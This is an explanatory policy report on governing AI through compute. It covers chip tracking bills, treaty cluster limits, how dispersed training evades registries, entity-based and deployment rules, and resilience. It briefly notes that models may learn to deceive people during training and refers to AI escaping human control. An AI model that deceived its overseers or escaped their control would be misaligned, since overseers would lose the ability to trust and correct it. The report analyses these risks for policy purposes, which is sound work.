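These ratings are Rahman's judgments, not trial results. The measures' combined effect matters more than any single rating, because a memory limit makes an evader use more sites, which gives a registry more chips to track and a whistleblower programme more potential informants.

### Bills in Congress

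As of 4 December 2026, no US law required location checks on AI chips, but Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act. The Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by checking their location or by monitoring stocks of them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, which Politico called a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

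Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

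The bill might not lead to signal-delay checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version lists location checks as one of several options, leaves the choice to the Commerce Department, and gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Another option is "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for these by moving chips, and says nuclear inspections happen at short notice to prevent such preparation. The objection is sensible, but the final text could differ from the March version.

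The bill is also aimed at smuggling. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it would do little about someone who assembled an unregistered network from chips inside the country. The two other chip bills going into the defence package would not fill that gap:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access.
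- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill separate from the three in the defence package, in 2026. It would let people report violations of the export controls on AI chips anonymously and offer them financial rewards for doing so. It would cover illegal shipments but not unauthorized training.

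### A developer with a government behind it

Most of these measures assume the government wants to find the developer. A government helping a developer could leave chips out of its own register, pay for them from a secret budget and punish anyone who talked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might deliberately undermine its own search for chips. Rahman gives whistleblower programmes a low rating against states because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another.

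Monitoring the supply of chips would still make cheating harder. Two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC still makes most of the processors. Inspectors at those companies' factories could count the chips being made and trace them to their buyers. This would work best against countries that can't make their own chips. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

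A government might not disperse its training. It could put several thousand chips in one military building, which would avoid the losses from slow connections and require fewer people. Measures that make dispersal expensive do little to prevent this. For such cases, Scher and colleagues rely on foreign intelligence, inspections and the threat of sanctions.

### A network with nothing to hide

Rahman's threat model is a single, well-resourced developer operating in secret. A voluntary network is almost the opposite, since it advertises for contributors. Anyone can find it, and a whistleblower would have no secret to reveal. The high ratings against private groups therefore don't apply to an open network.

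A percentage reward also depends on someone paying a penalty. If there were no company behind the network, a programme like the SEC's might have no money to share with an informant.

Registration would affect networks differently depending on their hardware. A run like Covenant-72B would have to use smaller nodes or register them. Pluralis-8B's contributors mostly had consumer GPUs, far below both the speed and memory limits. The memory limit would hardly affect them, because Pluralis had already split its model among machines with little memory. A registry would probably miss most of them too. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

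Their treaty would still apply to the network as a whole. If its machines together were more powerful than 16 H100s, they would count as one cluster and have to be in a declared facility, which is impossible for computers in hundreds of homes. Governments could order the organizer to stop, require cloud providers to cut off rented nodes and, as a last resort, pursue individual contributors. That might be manageable for the dozens of participants in Covenant-72B, but it would be much harder for a network as large as Node0-7.5B, which used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

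Scher and colleagues would also try to prevent such networks from improving. Their draft treaty restricts research on decentralized training methods that would allow dangerous AI development outside monitored facilities. If the coalition prohibited a line of research, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. But Google had published DiLoCo two years before the draft came out. Although a research ban could slow progress, it couldn't withdraw the methods that networks already use.

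## The case for regulating early, and the cost of widening control

If AI training is going to become harder to control, a government could give up on compute rules or introduce them soon, while they still work. The choice depends partly on whether a measure introduced now would keep working later. A rule that relies on satellites spotting large buildings loses its value once developers no longer need large buildings. A meter inside a chip would keep counting operations wherever the chip went, but the manufacturer has to install it before selling the chip.

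### Ansari's timetable

Ansari makes an argument for starting early that runs roughly as follows:

1. If dispersed training keeps scaling, regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier runs from their physical traces within a decade.
2. On-chip meters and similar controls would take chipmakers 18 months to 4 years to develop. It would take another 4 years for enough of the world's chips to have them.
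3. Governments can make chipmakers adopt these controls only while a few companies produce nearly all advanced chips, which may not last.
4. Development therefore has to start soon.

The estimates in step 2 come from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues and total five and a half to eight years. Ansari compares this with a window that closes in about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035, so it is probably already too late in the pessimistic scenario, while even the slowest programme would have about a year to spare in the optimistic one.

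Ansari doesn't calculate the closing dates from data, and the experts cited on chipmaking disagree about China's progress. One says China is generations behind in key equipment, another says its chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third reports that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". If self-sufficiency is decades away, governments have much longer than Ansari's scenarios suggest.

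Dispersed training wouldn't stop the meters from working, but it makes delay more harmful. If the meters aren't ready when training disperses, regulators can't fall back on looking for the building where it happens.

The long development times mainly affect treaties between rivals, who need to check each other's claims. Ansari finds that domestic regulation can work with existing tools, such as cloud billing records. The laws in the EU, California and New York don't depend on meeting a deadline in the 2030s.

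### Changes that governments can't undo

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes a broader case for early action. Barnett works at MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty with the 16-H100 limit. The paper asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to, and sorts the things that might stop them by how easily they could be reversed:

- **Almost impossible to reverse:** better algorithms, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.
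- **Difficult:** the spread of untracked chips, and advances in distributed training.
- **Reversible:** AI companies' political influence, and states' refusal to accept inspections.

Creating a dangerous model is hard to reverse because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training produces many copies on different chips. Since a finished model needs few chips to run, a government would have to watch far more machines to control it than to prevent its training.

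Barnett also argues that there will be no clear warning before it's too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for better evidence.

This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish when a government should act. If nobody can see the point of no return, it might be two years away or thirty, and the same argument would have supported acting in 2016. The case for acting *now* needs evidence that waiting does harm, and the growing number of chips provides some.

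### Chips that are already in use

Since most existing chips can't be converted, even a perfect meter would miss nearly everything sold before its introduction.

These older chips will soon be a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is a figure for new sales, but Epoch AI also found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year from now on, today's chips will make up

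1 ÷ 2.5^4 ≈ 2.6%

of it after four years. If every new chip had a meter from today, metered chips would supply 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 97% after four.

But an evader needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's supply. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Suppose that 1% of them, or 157,000, ended up in a secret project. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at 30% of full speed, they could perform

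157,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is four times the California threshold and not far below the total for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run.

Dispersing the chips would reduce the project's effective compute. With 16 chips at each site, the project would need almost 10,000 sites, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolated a sixfold loss for that many nodes. The model would then be about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still slightly more than the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Rahman gives as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

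Such a project would be hard to assemble. At the $25,000 that Rahman assumes for an H100, the chips alone would cost almost $4 billion, though old chips should get cheaper. Some would also wear out. Rahman cites about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when Meta trained Llama 3.1. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, about half would survive four years of constant use.

The falling share is reassuring if the main worry is that an evader will overtake the leading companies, but much less so if the worry is that one will train a model with some fixed dangerous ability.

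Delay increases the amount of compute that goes unmetered. If meters had become compulsory at the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents would have been left without them. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay would raise that to about 98 million. This seems a stronger reason to start early than Ansari's closing dates, because it doesn't depend on when China catches up in chipmaking.

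Most of these chips are not hidden. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Although ownership became more concentrated, the amount of compute outside those five companies still more than doubled over the period, because the world's total roughly tripled in 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

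### From data centres to private machines

Critics who accept all of this can still object that whenever developers find a way around a rule, the government needs a tighter one, and that the rules may eventually cover private computers. Ansari quotes a writer named Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". Mueller thinks governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is at best unrealistic.

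Barnett describes many of the steps, so this is more than a slippery-slope argument. The table starts with the reporting rule in President Biden's revoked executive order, then lists MIRI's proposed limits and the further measures Barnett discusses.

| Measure | Who would notice it |
| --- | --- |
| Report clusters above about 100,000 H100s | A few large companies |
| Register clusters above 16 H100s | Smaller companies and university research groups |
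| Limit the memory of unregistered clusters | Also owners of older chips with a lot of memory |
| Lower the cluster limit further | Small laboratories and some individuals |
| Have internet providers look for suspicious traffic | Potentially every internet customer |
| Restrict some AI research and interview researchers | Researchers, even those who own no chips |
| Monitor the running of dangerous models | Anyone with hardware that could run one |

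Barnett doesn't recommend introducing all of these now. Most are responses to things that may not happen, such as distributed training becoming good enough to produce a catastrophically dangerous model on small clusters. Barnett also says that if a single consumer GPU could train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible, so the approach isn't intended to end in control of private machines.

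How soon governments would come under pressure to go that far depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s for a few months. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, 16 H100s could do the same job after eight years, and a single H100 after ten and a half. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's treaty, algorithms would improve by only 50% a year. It would then take about 22 years before 16 H100s were enough, and about 28 years before one was.

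A government could thus postpone controls on small machines by slowing research, but that would itself greatly extend its control. Limiting researchers' computing power might not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and suggests combining limits with other approaches, such as legal frameworks. It also acknowledges that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

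Barnett would prefer narrow restrictions on research that makes AI more capable in general. But low-communication training is useful to universities with scattered hardware as well as to people evading regulation, so even a narrow rule would stop some harmless work.

### The burden on researchers, firms and privacy

Rahman answers that the proposed limits exclude ordinary computers. Workstations with four to eight GPUs fall below them. Rendering farms, which produce computer graphics, are mostly exempt from the memory limit because their chips use a different kind of memory.

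This is a good answer for individuals, but a weaker one for research groups. A university with a few hundred modern GPUs in one cluster would be far above the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's treaty and would have to accept monitoring. Ansari cites Puri's finding that models well below current thresholds can already pose significant risks, and that lowering the thresholds far enough to catch them would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

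Many firms with no interest in frontier models would also have to comply. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent chips through the cloud instead. These buyers would still have access to computing power, but they would depend more on the few large companies that already own most of it. Ansari warns that established AI companies could use centralized control over compute to shape the rules in their favour.

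Exemptions are less effective at protecting **privacy**, because a monitor needs some information about what customers are doing to tell training from other work. Technical methods can limit how much of this information the monitor sees, but Ansari says perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. Remote shutdown raises a similar problem between countries, since it would give a few chip-producing states power over everyone else's infrastructure.

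Whether these controls are worthwhile depends on the danger. Making universities register their clusters seems a small burden if one model could cause a catastrophe, but regular interviews with researchers are very hard to justify if the likely harm is more ordinary. The benefits are also less certain than the burdens, which begin when the rule does. Most of the benefit comes only if someone would otherwise have trained a dangerous model.

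### A fixed limit and cheaper chips

The exemption for ordinary computers may not last. At Rahman's price, 16 H100s cost $400,000, not counting servers and networking. Rahman estimates that a dollar currently buys 1.37 times as much AI computing power each year. At that rate, the same performance would cost about $114,000 after four years and $17,000 after ten. Epoch AI estimates faster growth of 49% a year since 2023, which would cut the price to about $7,400 after ten years. A limit that covers only serious laboratories in 2026 could therefore cover some home computers in 2036.

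Newer chips also reach the 1,280 GB memory limit in smaller groups. Nvidia's GH200 has up to 144 GB per chip, so nine would exceed it.

Officials could raise the limits as hardware gets cheaper, but more capable models would then go unregulated, which is also Ball's objection to raising training thresholds.

MIRI's treaty is supposed to avoid this problem by stopping most progress. Rahman assumes hardware would improve by only 6% a year under the treaty, so 16 H100s' worth of performance would still cost more than $220,000 after a decade. The reply that ordinary people are exempt is therefore much stronger if a country adopts the whole treaty than if it adopts only the cluster limit. A country that adopted the limit without slowing progress would have to keep revising it.

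### Preparing now and deciding later

Barnett's main reply to worries about overreach is that governments can prepare controls without using them yet. They could locate existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks with China. None of this would stop anyone from training a model. If the danger turned out to be small, governments would have wasted some money and effort, but AI development could have continued.

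Preparing to regulate isn't always separate from controlling. Barnett wants new chips to have always-on location checks and to stop working if they can't confirm where they are. That would be a form of control over every owner, even if the government never restricts training, and a later government with worse intentions could also use it.

Barnett's preparations also do little about better algorithms, one of the changes rated almost impossible to reverse, because restrictions on research would come only with the full regime. Preparation therefore preserves the option to act only for a limited time. A government could track every chip and still find, when it decided to act, that a dangerous model needed too few chips for tracking to help.

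Regulating before anyone understands the danger also has risks. Barnett acknowledges that researchers are only beginning to work out how AI might cause catastrophes, and that capability tests often miss important abilities. Ansari quotes Hooker, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". Officials might build an expensive regulatory system around training compute and then find that most of the danger comes from running models for longer.

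Early controls could even shorten the time available. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, in which overly strict rules sped up innovation in the rival country. If tight controls on chipmaking equipment led China to build its own supply chain sooner, they would weaken the concentration that Barnett wants to preserve. Lenient rules also failed in the model, because buyers kept getting around them.

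Despite the urgent timetable, Ansari makes only modest recommendations: governments should fund research on the missing hardware now and start agreeing on common standards for chip registries and customer checks. They should not pass laws that assume on-chip meters already exist, because nobody could enforce such laws and regulators would lose credibility.

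## Regulating developers and building resilience instead of counting compute

Dean Ball thinks compute thresholds are too brittle for lasting regulation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the leading AI companies instead of models. Other researchers would wait to intervene until somebody offers a model to users, or would prepare society for capabilities that are likely to spread anyway. Officials could do any of this without counting a training run's FLOP.

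### Rules for companies

Under entity-based regulation, a developer's own characteristics determine whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers any individual or organization that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development aimed at broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on compute.

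Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it, so a regulator can assess each drug as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal procedures fail. AI companies likewise keep changing what they offer, and some dangers don't come from any particular model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

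Spreading training across sites doesn't affect a rule based on research spending, because a company that spends $3 billion at ten sites has still spent $3 billion. Officials would also avoid some questions about what counts as training compute, such as whether to count work twice when a run crashes and restarts, or whether a model that keeps learning while people use it is still in training. They would still have to decide which research to include, because large technology companies do plenty of AI work unrelated to frontier models.

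A developer could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the common control tests in banking regulation. They also think the trick would be obvious, because only five to ten US companies develop frontier models.

Unlike a limit in FLOP, a limit in dollars also allows more computation as computing power gets cheaper. At the estimated rental price of Covenant-72B's hardware, $1 billion would buy about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year, as Rahman estimates, the same $1 billion would buy about 10^27 operations after four years. The limit would rise with the frontier without an amendment to the law, but increasingly capable models would fall below it.

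A month earlier, a working group convened by California's governor had advised against thresholds of this type. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group warned that tests based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players". It thought training compute might be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed, provided that legislators combined compute with other measures. The warning seems less serious for spending thresholds than for headcount thresholds, because a small team can build a frontier model but can't easily do it cheaply.

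### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no false statements about catastrophic risk.

A developer has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using its models internally. California therefore uses revenue to set how much a developer has to do, while Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using spending to decide which developers the law covers.

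The July version of Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act set revenue and spending thresholds in addition to a 10^26 compute threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer entered the middle tier with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending, measured over 36 months. The top tier required $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

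The choice of test matters for a startup that raises $2 billion, spends it all in one year on training a model, and earns nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it, while California would apply only the basic duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, praised the spending test for catching companies with modest revenue and enormous budgets, but a company with no revenue would not have met the July version's $50 million revenue requirement.

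The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Auditors can check revenue and spending in company accounts, but a volunteer network may have no accounts.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a related gap. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people build weapons, and rules for the largest companies wouldn't be enough. They think such rules would still be necessary, because new kinds of danger would continue to appear at the frontier. For the danger from models behind the frontier, they write that they "do not have any very good answer".

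### Rules for hosts and services

A government could also wait to act until somebody offers the model to the public. Serving a capable model to many people takes chips, a place to host the weights and usually a way to collect payment. Officials can give orders to the companies that supply these, even if they never find out who trained the model. Koonin (2026), in a Hoover Institution paper, considers regulating how people use AI within a country broadly feasible, but regulating frontier development much harder, partly because verification is difficult.

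The California working group suggested a mild version in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Websites that host models could regularly publish download figures, and services that run models could do the same for queries or users. This would help officials track the use of open models whose developers can't track it themselves, but it would miss copies that people share privately.

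How much protection the need for hardware provides depends on the size of the model. By the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model with about 290 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 580 GB, which just fits in the memory of a standard server with eight H100s. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the service would need

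1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 × 290 billion ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 operations a day.

About 220 H100s could supply that at 30% of full speed. Real services often run less efficiently and could need several times as many. Training the model in 100 days, by comparison, would have taken about 3,900 H100s. Kryś and colleagues point out that running models at scale costs more than most people can afford, but a network with enough hardware to train the model would have more than enough to serve it.

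If each contributor had one of these servers, each could run a complete copy of the model. Home computers would have to split the model, and every token would pass through all of them in turn. With ten computers and 50 milliseconds per step, a token would take half a second and a 500-token answer more than four minutes. The network could work on other users' requests in the meantime, so it might still produce a lot of text, but few people would want to chat with it. Kryś and colleagues report that developers are working on decentralized inference, and Toth and Oprisa have tried it with an untrained model.

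Blocking card payments might not stop such a service either, because it could charge in cryptocurrency. But that would put off many ordinary customers, and driving most of them away would reduce any harm that depends on how many people use the model.

Regulation achieves much less against a person who needs only one copy of a model. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that a capability that at first requires a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect its use in weapons development or enforce its safeguards.

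Deployment rules also come too late for some risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model may develop dangerous tendencies during training, such as deceiving people, and that its users usually cannot detect them. They add that rules on how people use AI can be very burdensome. By their reading, a bill Texas considered in 2025 might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Rules for the relatively few companies that host or run large models would avoid most of that burden.

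### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner proposes preparing for the spread of dangerous capabilities. After a frontier model first shows a capability, it takes time for that capability to become widely available, and Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen defences against it.

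The argument rests on the falling cost of reaching any fixed level of capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and, at times, military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

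Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. They therefore wanted to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. One of them, Lennart Heim, also helped write the main paper in favour of compute governance, so support for resilience doesn't imply opposition to compute rules. Kryś and colleagues also call for research on resilience, because they expect decentralized training to help spread powerful models.

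Repairing software shows how much the length of the buffer can matter. Suppose a company's newest model finds a serious flaw in a program that runs on 100,000 machines, and a model that anyone can download will be able to find the same flaw 18 months later. It takes three months to write a repair. After that, half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every three months, so their number halves five times before the second model arrives:

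100,000 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 3,100.

If the buffer were only six months, the number of vulnerable machines would halve once, to 50,000. These numbers are invented, but slow installation is a familiar problem. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Encryption is a recent example. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. Organizations can respond to such a warning by replacing vulnerable systems, but they can't protect encrypted data that somebody has already copied.

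Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to change their security practices. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances very quickly, governments may face several new threats at once.

Toner suggests defending against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, but stresses that these are an outsider's rough ideas. Some could take years. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, so part of it has passed.

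### A loose group above 10^25 FLOP

Suppose 50 contributors with no company behind them train a model using slightly more than 10^25 FLOP. At the estimated rental price of Covenant-72B's hardware, this would cost about $34 million, or $680,000 per contributor. The model would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but California's SB 53 wouldn't apply because its threshold is ten times higher (DLA Piper, 2025).

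| Approach | Before training | During training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for companies | No duties, since nobody plans to spend $1 billion | No duties | No duties for the group, but a regulated company that used the model would have to manage the risks |
| Rules for hosts and services | No effect | No effect | Hosts remove the weights and commercial services refuse to run them, but private copies remain |
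| Resilience | Defenders fix weaknesses that frontier models have already revealed | Defenders can follow an open network's progress and set deadlines | Attacks do less damage and recovery is faster |

Entity-based rules fail here because there is no obvious entity to regulate, and even if a court treated all 50 contributors as one, they would have spent only 3.4% of the $1 billion limit. Lowering the limit to $30 million would put their combined spending above it, but would also cover many of the startups that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare. Entity-based rules could therefore replace compute thresholds for companies like OpenAI and Google, but not for this group. The EU's compute threshold does cover the group's model, although enforcing it would require someone who counts as the provider.

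Rules for hosts complement compute rules by providing another chance to act after training. They could replace compute rules only for harms that need many users.

Resilience is also mainly a complement to compute regulation, because it takes time to build. In the software example, each extra three months halved the number of vulnerable machines, so a compute rule that only delayed the group would still help. Toner supports limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and thinks export controls can realistically reduce the number of developers with frontier-scale clusters, though they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement.

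To deal with misuse by terrorists or criminals, Toner would build resilience instead of using compute rules to keep a fixed capability from everyone indefinitely. Toner explicitly doesn't extend this argument to AI that escapes human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent that loss of control, so if the danger is real, resilience is a poor substitute for the strictest compute rules.
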